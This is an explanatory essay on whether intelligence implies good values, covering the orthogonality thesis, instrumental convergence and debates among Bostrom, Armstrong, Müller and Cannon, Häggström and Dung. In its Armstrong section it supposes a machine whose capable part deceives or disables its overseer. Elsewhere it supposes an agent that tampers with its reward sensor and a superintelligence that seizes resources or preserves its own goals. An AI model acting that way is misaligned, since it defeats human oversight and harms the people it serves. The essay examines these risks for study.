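# What human aims show about machine goals: the argument that intelligence does not imply good values

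## The argument from human aims and the terms it uses

The argument from human aims holds that a highly intelligent machine could have bad aims, as many humans do. Humans are the most intelligent species known, yet many use their intelligence to pursue money, sex, religious obedience or conquest in ways that harm themselves and others. The argument belongs to the debate over AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Part of that debate concerns superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every field. One question is whether its builders would have to give it decent goals or whether it would arrive at them by thinking.

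In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), which covers nine studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found that people who read about a more intelligent agent expected it to be more moral. In some of the studies, they told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. Participants still expected a boost in intelligence to make the agent more concerned to help others, avoid harm and be fair. The effect was about twice as large for a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI (1.07 standard deviations) as for a man called Tom (0.56).

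### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and draws its conclusion in two stages.

1. Humans are highly intelligent: they predict, plan and choose means to ends better than any other known species.
2. Many humans use that intelligence to pursue money, sex, religious obedience or conquest in ways that harm themselves or other people.
3. At least some of them want these things for their own sake, and are not just mistaken about how to get something else.
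4. High intelligence can therefore exist together with harmful or pointless final goals.
5. Intelligence has no tighter link to good goals in machines than it has in humans.
6. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have harmful or pointless final goals.

Examples that support step 2 include a financier who keeps defrauding pensioners despite having more money than the family could ever spend, a politician who wrecks a career and a marriage for an affair, a believer who refuses a sick child treatment because a preacher forbids it, and a general who invades a neighbouring country for glory. The argument requires only cases where the pursuit does harm, and doesn't depend on any view of money, sex or religion in themselves.

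Few writers dispute steps 1 and 2. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Price and Vold describe humans as "far from reliably human-friendly" and add that people also do terrible things to other sentient creatures. Step 3 is harder to establish. If the financier and the general are only confused about what would make them happy, better thinking might correct their aims, and their conduct would be evidence of too little intelligence. Step 5 can also be challenged, because it applies a finding about evolved animals to machines that people build and train.

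### Intelligence, final goals and instrumental goals

The usual definition of intelligence in this debate is deliberately minimal. It comes from an influential paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which uses the word for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A poisoner who plans well is intelligent in this sense. To show how little the definition requires, Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan impeccably around his indifference and so be very intelligent.

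Other philosophers define the terms so that nobody counts as fully intelligent or rational unless their ends are reasonable too. Such a definition would make the argument's conclusion false by stipulation and put step 1 in doubt. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the choice of word irrelevant to safety. He points out in *Orthogonality Thesis* that a machine able to enclose a star in solar collectors has the same power over the world whatever people call it.

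A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve something else. Money is the standard example of an instrumental goal. People want it for what it can buy, as the philosopher Leonard Dung writes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* The same activity can be either kind of goal, depending on the person. One neighbour learns carpentry because the house needs a table, and another because carpentry is pleasant. This example comes from *Orthogonality*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the site Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote to accompany their book on the dangers of superintelligence. A rough test is whether the person would carry on if the activity no longer served any other purpose.

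The human examples differ under that test. Bostrom observes that people accumulate wealth far beyond their needs largely to gain status, mates, friends and influence, which would make money a means even for many who seem obsessed with it.

Money also illustrates what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same means because those means help with almost any goal. He lists survival, the preservation of one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. A missionary society and a drug cartel both want money, and a conqueror can use land and security for many purposes. So if many people share a harmful pursuit, that is weak evidence that they share a harmful final goal. An agent can also do great damage in pursuing a goal that is harmless in itself. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only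 goal is to calculate the digits of pi, and which takes resources that people need so that it can calculate more digits. However, expansion may use more resources than it is worth to an agent without efficient technology, and competitors of similar power may already hold whatever is worth taking.

### The orthogonality thesis

The general claim behind the argument is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which treats an agent's intelligence and its final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. On this view, an immensely capable machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

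The reasoning is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this with aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People could work out how to make a great many paperclips without any special difficulty, and they would remember to eat, do research and keep the factories running along the way. The same calculations could therefore direct an agent that wants paperclips without being paid for them. The weak form of the thesis is only that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own workings, and that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

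Dung argues that a very clever agent might well notice that paperclips are pointless and still have no reason to want something better. Replacing a goal usually makes that goal less likely to be achieved. For example, someone who wants their football team to win has a reason to avoid acquiring a different goal, since they might then join the opposing side.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. Complex motivations require memory and processing power, so a very simple system may not be able to have them. A machine that can rewrite itself and has an urgent goal of becoming stupid will not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about logical possibility, so giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may still be hard in practice. Bostrom does not deny that moral truths exist or that they can motivate someone. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them,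 an agent could still plan flawlessly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, writes more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too complex for any agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He excludes both kinds and defends the thesis for the rest.

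Human misconduct supports only the weaker claim that intelligence does not guarantee good values, which one brilliant and malicious person is enough to establish. No number of such people could show that an intelligent agent can have almost any goal, because all human goals come from minds of nearly the same build. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to other humans but would be close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. His own case for the thesis rests on the nature of planning and does not depend on human misconduct.

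### Three conclusions that need different evidence

Writers use the human examples to support three different claims about intelligence and values:

- Possibility: intelligence does not guarantee good values.
- Tendency: intelligence does not tend to bring good values, so a cleverer agent is no more likely to have them.
- Prediction: highly intelligent machines will probably have bad values.

A single general who invaded a neighbouring country supports the possibility claim if a historian can show that he planned brilliantly and wanted glory for its own sake. To test the tendency claim, a researcher would have to measure the intelligence of many people and find out whether the cleverer ones want conquest as often as the rest, after allowing for the fact that clever people more often reach positions from which they can order an invasion. The prediction needs evidence about machines, which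 no study of generals can supply: what goals developers aim for, how reliably training instils them, and whether tests catch the failures.

The possibility claim can be true even if the tendency claim and the prediction are false. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 in every 1,000 highly intelligent people would start a war for glory if they could, compared with 60 in every 1,000 people of average intelligence. Those 20 are enough to make the possibility claim true, but the tendency claim is false because the share is two thirds lower in the more intelligent group. If developers also train their machines carefully, and only one system in 1,000 ends up with a harmful aim of any kind, the prediction is false too. If developers are careless, the prediction could come true even though intelligence improves people, as long as machines lack whatever makes more intelligent people better.

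Something like the favourable case may already hold for some systems. Myers and Everett cite evidence that the more capable AI models now in use tend to match human moral judgements more closely. They attribute this to expensive safety training rather than to intelligence itself, and warn that the pattern could end if developers cut back on that training.

The main defenders of the orthogonality thesis are careful on this point, at least in places. Armstrong says the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that they must work to instil the goals they want. Yudkowsky and Soares, who do predict disaster, write on If Anyone Builds It that the thesis has no bearing on how easy it is to create any particular goal in an AI. They base their prediction on a separate argument about how training works.

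In looser discussion, people confuse these claims, partly because of the thesis's name. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, but many readers know it from statistics, where it suggests "uncorrelated", so they mistake a claim about possibility for a claim about tendency. Even careful authors sometimes confuse the two. Armstrong's abstract describes Bostrom's thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence are "independent of each other", though his paper argues only that certain agents can exist. Myers and Everett explain that the thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and morality, but a few paragraphs later they write that an AI's intelligence should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals, which could be true only if there were no correlation.

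Even if goals are independent of intelligence and only a small fraction of possible goals is safe for humans, it does not follow that a machine's goals will almost certainly be unsafe. That prediction treats the machine as a random draw from every possible mind, but developers do not choose their designs at random. A writer who meets this objection can retreat to the easily defended claim that bad goals are possible, then return to the stronger claim later. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a similar complaint about the paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips. It accepts the example as an illustration that intelligence does not guarantee human values, but objects when writers also use it to assume that so crude a goal would survive long reflection.

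Critics of the thesis can make the opposite mistake. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has objected that intelligence seems to improve people's values. A commenter on the post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* replied that he was objecting to a stronger claim than the thesis makes.

### Three comparisons

Step 1 of the argument is that humans are highly intelligent, which raises the question of compared with whom. The possibility claim doesn't need an answer, since it requires only that the same person have both intelligence and bad aims. Showing a tendency does require a comparison, and writers have used three: humans with other species, cleverer people with less clever people, and later societies with earlier ones.

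Humans reason better than any other animal and are the only animal to have run a slave trade. But humans are one species with one ancestry, and they differ from other animals in many ways besides intelligence. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* suggests that if people had evolved from orangutans or elephants, which are also among the most intelligent animals, they might link intelligence less with dominance and more with cooperation. Evolution also led single cells to join together into larger organisms, which an optimist can cite as an early case of growing cooperation.

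A comparison among people holds ancestry roughly constant, which makes it the best of the three for testing a tendency, but it requires both clever and less clever people. Armstrong's list of famous scientists includes only clever people, so it shows that their morals vary wildly but cannot show a trend. A trend found between ordinary and gifted humans would also cover only a very short stretch of a scale that included superintelligence.

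Comparisons between societies usually favour the optimists. The economist Scott Sumner has argued that agents grow more ethical as they grow more intelligent, and *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* takes him to be extrapolating mainly from human trends. It accepts that cooperation has spread and gives odds of over 90% that cooperative agents will dominate the future, but doubts that they will cooperate with humans. People judge past morals by present standards, so history would look like progress even if moral opinion were only following fashion. The paper also suggests that wealth does more than intelligence to improve how humans treat animals, because people know the ethical case against factory farming but respond mostly to the price of chicken. Later societies have more wealth, more knowledge and different institutions, none of which is intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

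A trend from any of these comparisons would still have to carry over to machines. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, another page on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that at least some people become kinder as they learn and reflect, but call this "a contingent fact about us".

Writers on this argument hold five main views. Some say humans prove that intelligence does not guarantee good values. Others say foolish aims are failures of reason, and a third group says intelligence tends to improve what people want. A fourth group thinks human drives are poor evidence about machines, and a fifth treats humans as an example of how a training process shapes goals. Their disagreements depend on three questions: whether people pursue money, sex, obedience and conquest as final goals or by mistake, how intelligence and harmful conduct are related among people,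 and what AI systems themselves show about capability and values.

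## The view that humans prove intelligence guarantees nothing

According to Armstrong, the belief that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally is surprisingly common. One version he cites builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. A single exception would disprove a claim about every intelligent agent, and human history offers many candidates. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists reasons people give for not worrying about AI, including the claim that a superintelligence will naturally be compassionate. It replies that some intelligent people in sophisticated societies show no benevolence.

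### What the counterexample needs

Armstrong takes his examples from science, since scientists and mathematicians are the stereotype of high intelligence. He names four who did something evil when they had the chance. Oswald Teichmüller, a mathematician, and Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics, were committed Nazis. Ted Kaczynski, another mathematician, killed three people with homemade bombs. Shirō Ishii, a microbiologist, ran the Japanese army unit that tested biological weapons on prisoners.

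To count as a counterexample, one of these men must have had the intelligence and the bad values at the same time. He does not have to be typical, so he would still be a counterexample even if a thousand other microbiologists were kind.

One objection is that Ishii wanted weapons, not suffering, so the cruelty was only a means. This matters to anyone who says he had a terrible final goal, and whether such human aims are final is a separate dispute. But the objection does not support the claim that intelligence brings good values, because someone with good values would have cared enough about the prisoners to stop, whatever the weapons were worth. The counterexample therefore works if an intelligent person lacks a good final goal, such as concern for other people, even if he has no evil one.

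Even if intelligent people know what is right, they may not care about doing it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of human sociopaths, who can be intelligent and aware of morality without acting on it. Dung describes a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent ethics papers and gives good advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, and Dung suggests that psychopaths might be real examples.

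Psychopaths may not be pure examples of intelligence without moral concern. The essay *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* points out that social and moral instincts vary widely among people, but its author knows of no human who has none. Psychopaths are thus better evidence that an intelligent person can have very weak moral concern than that one can have none. Even so, very weak moral concern in an intelligent person is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees good values.

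The implications for AI are modest. Armstrong wrote in a 2012 draft that his paper would succeed if people who expect a clever machine to work out the right morality were forced to argue for that view instead of assuming it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly concludes that if most possible final goals would lead an agent to seek power, the developers of a very capable system should not be extremely confident before its release that it won't.

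### From human goals to machine goals

Ishii was human, so his case does not by itself show what a machine could want. Armstrong tries to get from humans to machines with an argument from what he calls the span of human motivations. He starts with the range of goals that people have had, applies that range to machines of human ability, widens it, and then extends it to superhuman machines.

#### The range of human goals

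Armstrong's list includes saints, serial killers, foot-fetishists, firefighters, conceptual artists and people who eat parts of themselves. He adds the crowds who once watched torture and executions for entertainment. He notes that biographies of famous people probably understate the range, because a society has to tolerate someone before they can become prominent in it.

Some of these labels describe a job or a compulsion, which leaves the person's final goal unclear. A commenter on the draft objected that many people with strong fetishes would happily lose them and that some serial killers hate their own urges. The reply was that Armstrong had made "an existence argument", so other people's reluctance did not matter. That is a fair answer if the aim is to find one intelligent person with a terrible goal. It is less satisfactory here because the list is meant to show that human goals are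 extremely varied, and each doubtful entry narrows the range it demonstrates.

#### The bridge to machines

The next premise is that if people can build a human-level AI, they can build one with any goal a human has ever had. Armstrong calls an AI human-level if it can do any task at least as well as an average person. The premise follows immediately for a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's brain, because a faithful copy of a serial killer's brain would have the killer's goals.

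Even this case holds only if the emulation is faithful. Bostrom accepts that an emulation might inherit its original's motives, but warns that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

For other designs, Armstrong argues only about what is likely. Evolution produced human minds, so an artificial version of evolution could presumably produce something similar. Engineers have no other model of general intelligence, so they will probably imitate this one. Human goals are also the easiest for people to understand, so he thinks they are the easiest to implement.

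The last of these inferences is the weakest. Parents understand honesty and still can't reliably instil it in their children. A killer's desires may also depend on hormones, a body and a childhood, and a differently built machine might have no equivalent of these. The premise is awkward for pessimists too, because if builders can give a machine any goal that a human has had, they can give it a saint's goals as easily as a killer's. The danger would then come from builders who are malicious, careless or mistaken about what they want, rather than from any general difficulty in producing a decent machine.

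#### Stretching the range

Armstrong then describes ways to push a machine's goals beyond anything a human has wanted. Trainers could start with a saintly AI and reward it for ever more saintly behaviour. They could also run whole societies of fast AIs under unusual social pressures and see what those AIs came to want. Both methods assume that training changes what the agent wants, not just how it acts while someone is scoring it.

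A more direct method is to change the goal itself. Armstrong imagines a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in poor countries, who never meets the people saved and has no wish to. If "saving lives" were replaced with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe", the same dedication and planning might serve the new goal. He admits that this is speculative. It works only if someone can replace the goal without damaging the rest of the mind, which is close to what defenders of the orthogonality thesis need to establish.

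Armstrong's most inventive proposal turns instrumental goals into final ones. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything the gunman demands, and the threat does not make them less intelligent. Instrumental goals are also much more varied than final ones. People fill in forms, walk dogs, bomb villages and put sharks into tanks, usually for the sake of something else. Armstrong therefore suggests building the roles of gunman and victim into one machine. A simple component monitors a measurable goal and punishes or erases the rest of the system if it fails to meet that goal, while a human-level component does the work to survive. He compares this to employment, since some people will organise the logistics of a genocide for a salary.

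The machine as a whole would behave as though it wanted whatever the simple component measured. But its capable part would still want only to survive, and would have good reason to deceive or disable a less intelligent overseer. Armstrong replies that a humanlike component would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors. That may be right, but it relies on human psychology in a step that was supposed to extend the argument beyond humans.

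His other tricks include designing an agent whose only aim is to frustrate another agent, even a dead one. He regards this as an extreme form of ordinary human vengefulness. Another trick is to have a committee of agents with different goals negotiate a joint objective. He concludes that with all these tricks, builders could "nearly certainly" give a human-level AI any goal that humans can comprehend.

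#### Superhuman machines

Armstrong says that the thesis "seems the most vulnerable" for superhuman AI. People are unlikely to write a superintelligence directly. It would come out of a process, such as directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, that might be unable to reach every goal. He considers two ways the thesis could fail. Under "incompleteness", whole categories of goals would be out of reach. Under "convergence", every human-designed superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals, narrower than the present human range.

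His main argument against convergence is that designers would try to prevent it. An agent has reason to build a successor that shares its goals, just as it has reason to keep those goals itself. For convergence to happen, all such designers would have to fail, including those who foresaw it and took precautions. He also quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

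A second argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. The AI would ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies this has to say that only agents with certain final goals can get accurate predictions, which is hard to believe. However, the argument assumes that someone can build an Oracle that answers honestly, and that a human-level AI would think of the right actions to ask about.

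Readers of the 2012 draft found other gaps. One suggested that, to improve itself beyond some point, an AI might need "philosophical ability", or skill at solving confusing problems that are hard to formalise, and that this ability might lead every agent that had it to the same conclusion about what to want. Armstrong answered that he was trying to show that convergence was very unlikely, not impossible. The reader thought "very unlikely" was still too strong. After looking at an earlier essay by this reader, Armstrong called the case for convergence very weak but granted that it provided "some small evidence".

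Another reader proposed that bad goals might be possible but unstable. A superintelligence could keep a bad goal as long as nothing disturbed it, but any small drift would move it towards the right goals. Most of Armstrong's arguments concern whether a machine with a given goal can exist or whether determined designers could build one, so they barely address this suggestion. If it were true, a hostile superintelligence could only be built deliberately, not result from a bug.

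*a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* makes the more general complaint that Armstrong refutes only an extreme version of convergence. Superintelligent machines might tend strongly towards similar motives, as humans do, even if exceptions are possible. Armstrong's arguments do not bear on how likely that is. He partly concedes this in the published paper, where he writes that his results cannot be considered to "prove" the thesis for agents that people could build. He defends the weaker claim that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals.

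The draft also contained a forecast that the published version leaves out. Armstrong expected the thesis to have "pretty much collapsed" in practice by the eve of the first human-level AIs. In theory, people could still build an AI with any goal, but by then they would know which methods developers were using, what goals the developers were aiming for and how the attempts tended to fail. He expected this knowledge to be far more informative than the range of possible goals.

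### Arguments that need no humans

Two other arguments reach the same conclusion without using any facts about people. Armstrong begins one with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable way the world might work and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but the mathematics is the same whatever the reward is for.

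To get from this ideal to something that could exist, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like agent a goal and asking it to design a machine, within ordinary physical limits, that would pursue that goal as well as possible. The result would be a highly capable real-world agent with that goal. A critic who denies that such an agent can exist must make what Armstrong considers an extraordinary claim, that for some goal even a designer with unlimited intelligence would fail, as would a human society with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem, and every possible course of evolution or reinforcement learning.

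The draft started from the claim that AIXI would work with any "utility function", meaning any ranking of outcomes. A commenter pointed out that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, can maximise only a signal that arrives through its own senses, not the number of paperclips in the world. The published paper refers to reward signals instead. The difference matters because an agent that maximises a signal might tamper with the sensor and ignore the paperclips.

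The other argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares give on the If Anyone Builds It website, resembles Yudkowsky's example of the paid paperclips. A competent person who must sell huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes to feed a family would keep selling them even after realising that cubes are boring, unless other work paid equally well. In another mind, the same calculations could control action directly, with no family or payment involved.

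On their account, such a machine could predict what humans would call good, and could get top marks in a written ethics exam, without those predictions influencing what it did. In the same way, it could predict which jokes people would find funny without finding them funny itself.

The argument is persuasive if the ability to plan does not depend on the goals that planning serves. But the human cube-maker has many other concerns, including curiosity, pride and fear of failure, which may have helped produce the skill. Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic would need to show that an agent must have particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He leaves open whether trainers could produce competence across a wide range of real-world tasks no matter what they rewarded.

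Ishii was a real person, so we know that a mind like his can exist. AIXI and the cube-maker are imaginary, and a sceptic can always suspect that some hidden obstacle would prevent such minds from existing. Ishii also acquired his abilities by learning, among people who taught and practised ordinary morality, and he still did what he did. The cube argument describes a finished mind but does not explain how one could come about.

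The human examples are limited evidence, however, because nobody on Armstrong's list is more intelligent than a human or wants anything as alien as titanium cubes. Ishii is evidence that intelligence can coexist with indifference to other people's lives, but not that it can coexist with indifference to everything humans care about.

### A small cluster among possible minds

Bostrom gives a reason to be cautious about drawing any conclusion from the variety of human goals. He describes all human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of possible minds. In his example, someone who saw the brains of Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill side by side might be unable to tell which was whose. Under a microscope the brains would look even more alike, with the same layers of cortex, types of neuron and chemical messengers. Bostrom allows that seemingly small differences can have large effects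 on how a brain works.

People also tend to project human motives onto other minds, which Bostrom illustrates with an example from Yudkowsky. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect that evolved separately from humans would find women attractive. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its offspring, but Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

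The similarities between humans limit what Armstrong's list can establish. The space of human motivations, which he calls "vast", is vast by the standards of human life, but even a saint and a serial killer both have bodies that need food, grew up among other people, and inherited nearly the same brain.

Dogs, for comparison, are one species, yet a chihuahua may weigh two kilograms and a mastiff a hundred. Someone who had studied only dogs would know for certain that a mammal can weigh a hundred kilograms, and no later discovery about other mammals could overturn this. They would be wrong to conclude that no mammal weighs more, since whales do, or that no mammal can fly, since bats can. They also couldn't work out what share of mammals weigh less than ten kilograms.

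The counterexample still holds for the same reason, however small the cluster of human minds is. The absence of a goal among humans is much weaker evidence. Nobody devotes a life to counting grains of sand for its own sake, but that may reflect human ancestry rather than a limit on minds in general.

The rarity of ruthless people is an equally poor guide to how machines will behave. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an optimist who points out that nearly all the minds anyone has met, human or AI, are not ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes replies that minds do not appear at random, and that AI algorithms differ from one another far more than people do. Evolution gave humans social instincts, and a machine built on other principles would need some other source of restraint. Byrnes also predicts that superintelligent machines will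 be ruthless unless researchers find new techniques. That prediction depends on his views about particular training methods, but his objection to generalizing from familiar minds does not.

Pessimists cannot generalize from humans to machines either, since a high rate of cruelty among intelligent humans would not show that machines will be cruel at a similar rate. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* adds that the common origin of all known intelligent minds could mean either of two things. Minds with a different origin might combine intelligence and motives in ways nobody has seen. Alternatively, evolution or a close imitation of it might be the only practical way to produce such intelligence. In that case, artificial minds would resemble human ones, and the range of human minds would be a better guide to them than Bostrom's picture suggests.

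The case for worrying about machines also does not depend on finding intelligent people with bad aims. Dung raises the possibility that intelligence and final goals are independent in AI systems but not in humans, because humans often reconsider what they ultimately want, while a system's training may fix its goals by a process separate from its reasoning. If so, an intelligent machine might still be unsafe even if every intelligent human would become good after enough reflection.

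## The view that foolish aims are failures of reason

Armstrong's counterexamples work only if Ishii and the others were intelligent in every sense that matters. Some philosophers would deny that they were, on the view that a man who plans a weapons programme brilliantly but never asks whether anything could justify it has left part of his thinking undone. If they are right, human cruelty and folly show how far people fall short of full intelligence, and a fully intelligent mind might have better aims.

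### Intelligence that includes judging goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival is invalid because it uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Here "intelligence" means what Müller and Cannon call general intelligence, that of a mind like a human's but much better at nearly everything. The second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Here the word means only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense, but not the conclusion drawn from combining them.

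One repair is to use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout the argument. Müller and Cannon think this makes the premise about goals hard to believe, because general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on the task and stop. A defender of the orthogonality thesis might answer that intelligent agents cannot or would not reflect on their goals, would never revise them, or would revise them without changing what they do. Müller and Cannon reply that humans do sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act on the new ones.

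The other repair is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. But a chess program that knows nothing beyond the board is no threat to anyone. In the usual stories, it becomes dangerous when it starts to think more widely and works out that it would win more often if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They consider it arbitrary to suppose, as the standard picture does, that this machine can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go.

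They also compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. This example does not quite show what they need, because the general gives up the battle to serve the war. She never asks whether to fight the war at all, and many conquerors have been flexible in the same way.

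### Why a reflective machine might keep its goal

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence may be instrumental. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since by definition it can do any thinking that humans can, and might sometimes do so. But he doubts that reflection would change those goals, because a paperclip maximiser would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it would lead to. If a machine did give up paperclips after discovering something worthier, Häggström would say that its goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something better.

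He does describe one way to convert a paperclip maximiser. A more powerful machine captures it and offers to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it rewrites its goal to ecosystem preservation. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor can find. Under the standard theories of rational choice, the maximiser reflects on its final goal and replaces it, solely because it calculates that doing so will lead to more paperclips.

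Häggström answers that AlphaGo's descendant could consider any thought a human can, including the thought that killing everyone would be bad. Whether it accepts that thought depends on whether the thought is true, since greater intelligence should make an agent less likely to believe falsehoods. The thought is false if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", but true if "bad" means "leaves the world with less pleasure and more suffering", and the machine can recognize that truth without caring about it.

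Dung gives Müller and Cannon a similar answer, that a superintelligence able to reconsider its goals might still have no motive to change them. An obvious objection is that humans change their final goals. One of Dung's replies is to count only basic biological drives as final goals in humans, because people cannot reason themselves out of needing food or oxygen. Hunger strikers fit this account fairly well, since they override the drive to eat but still have it. Religious converts are harder to fit, because they may come to value for its own sake something they did not care about before.

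Häggström instead attributes human flexibility to confusion. In his view, humans have poor insight into what they ultimately want, if they ultimately want anything, so they try out goals until one suits them and are easily influenced by other people. On this account, a machine that knew exactly what it wanted would be less flexible. He suggests that the closest human equivalent to such a machine is a heroin addict who robs his own mother to pay for the next dose.

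He later admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of this kind. The argument also works best for a machine with a single goal. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another and they have to decide which matters more. A machine with many final goals might do the same and revise some of them, but a machine with only one would have no other goal to weigh it against. Neither paper shows which kind of machine developers will build.

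### Better information and moral truth

Reflection could still lead to good values if the facts favoured some goals over others. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) presents this as a dispute between followers of two eighteenth-century philosophers, David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Humeans hold that desires are beyond rational criticism, so people may learn how to get what they want by learning about the world, but this should not change what they want. Kantians hold that some things are worth wanting and others are not. They think that gaining knowledge should change people's desires, and that the desires of rational beings will eventually converge.

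A reader of the post objected that this is unfair to both philosophers. Hume never denied that facts can change a desire. For example, someone who wants a glass of gin will no longer want to drink it after learning that it contains petrol. Kant's basic principle is purely formal and does not prescribe any particular end. The dispute is therefore over whether knowledge can change final goals. Both sides can agree that better information would help a miser who hoards money because he wrongly believes it will make him happy.

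The post suggests that the pursuit of knowledge might lead rational agents to converge on the same goals. Knowledge helps with almost any goal, so every rational agent will want it. A superintelligence trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and the discovery might transform what it wanted. But the usefulness of knowledge explains only why the machine would investigate. The argument still lacks a reason why the machine would change its goals because of what it found.

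Convergence might not be good for humans either. The post warns that superintelligences might conclude that people do not matter. Only a rational agent that understands goals and suffering from the inside could be reliably friendly, but if Kant is right, such an agent's values will converge on whatever reason requires. Trying to make it friendly could therefore leave its builders worse off than not trying. Häggström mentions a possibility Bostrom discusses, that pleasure is the only thing of value. If that were true, a superintelligence that acted on it would have a strong reason to rearrange all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produced the most pleasure.

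*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* relies on moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. The essay argues that a mind vastly more intelligent than any human would discover these truths, just as it would learn mathematics, and that if it were fully rational it would act on them. It compares a brilliant paperclip maximiser to a mind that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it rejects. Both are equally easy to imagine, but nobody expects a superintelligence to be a creationist, because its general reasoning ability would correct the error. On this view, that ability would correct worthless goals too.

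The author holds this view tentatively, with about 85% confidence in moral realism and about 50% in the orthogonality thesis. The author raises the figure for realism to 92.5% with a wager that people may as well assume realism is true, since nothing matters if it is false. This step is wrong, because a wager might give people a reason to act as if there were moral truths, but it cannot make it more likely that there are any for a machine to discover.

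### Realism, internalism and the amoralist

Several commenters on the essay objected that a machine might discover the moral truth and ignore it. To rule this out, the argument needs motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. The full argument then has three premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would know them.
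3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

It follows that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Häggström set out an argument of this kind in earlier work, although he doubts its premises. He calls the combined premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and concedes that if they all hold, most of his case for expecting a machine to keep its goal fails.

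The premises have respectable support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of metaethicists, who specialise in the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured its denial. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

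Many internalists also hold a weaker version of the third premise. Some say that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Others say that stronger motives can override the moral one. On that view, a machine that cared slightly about human lives and far more about paperclips would still choose the paperclips, which would be disastrous.

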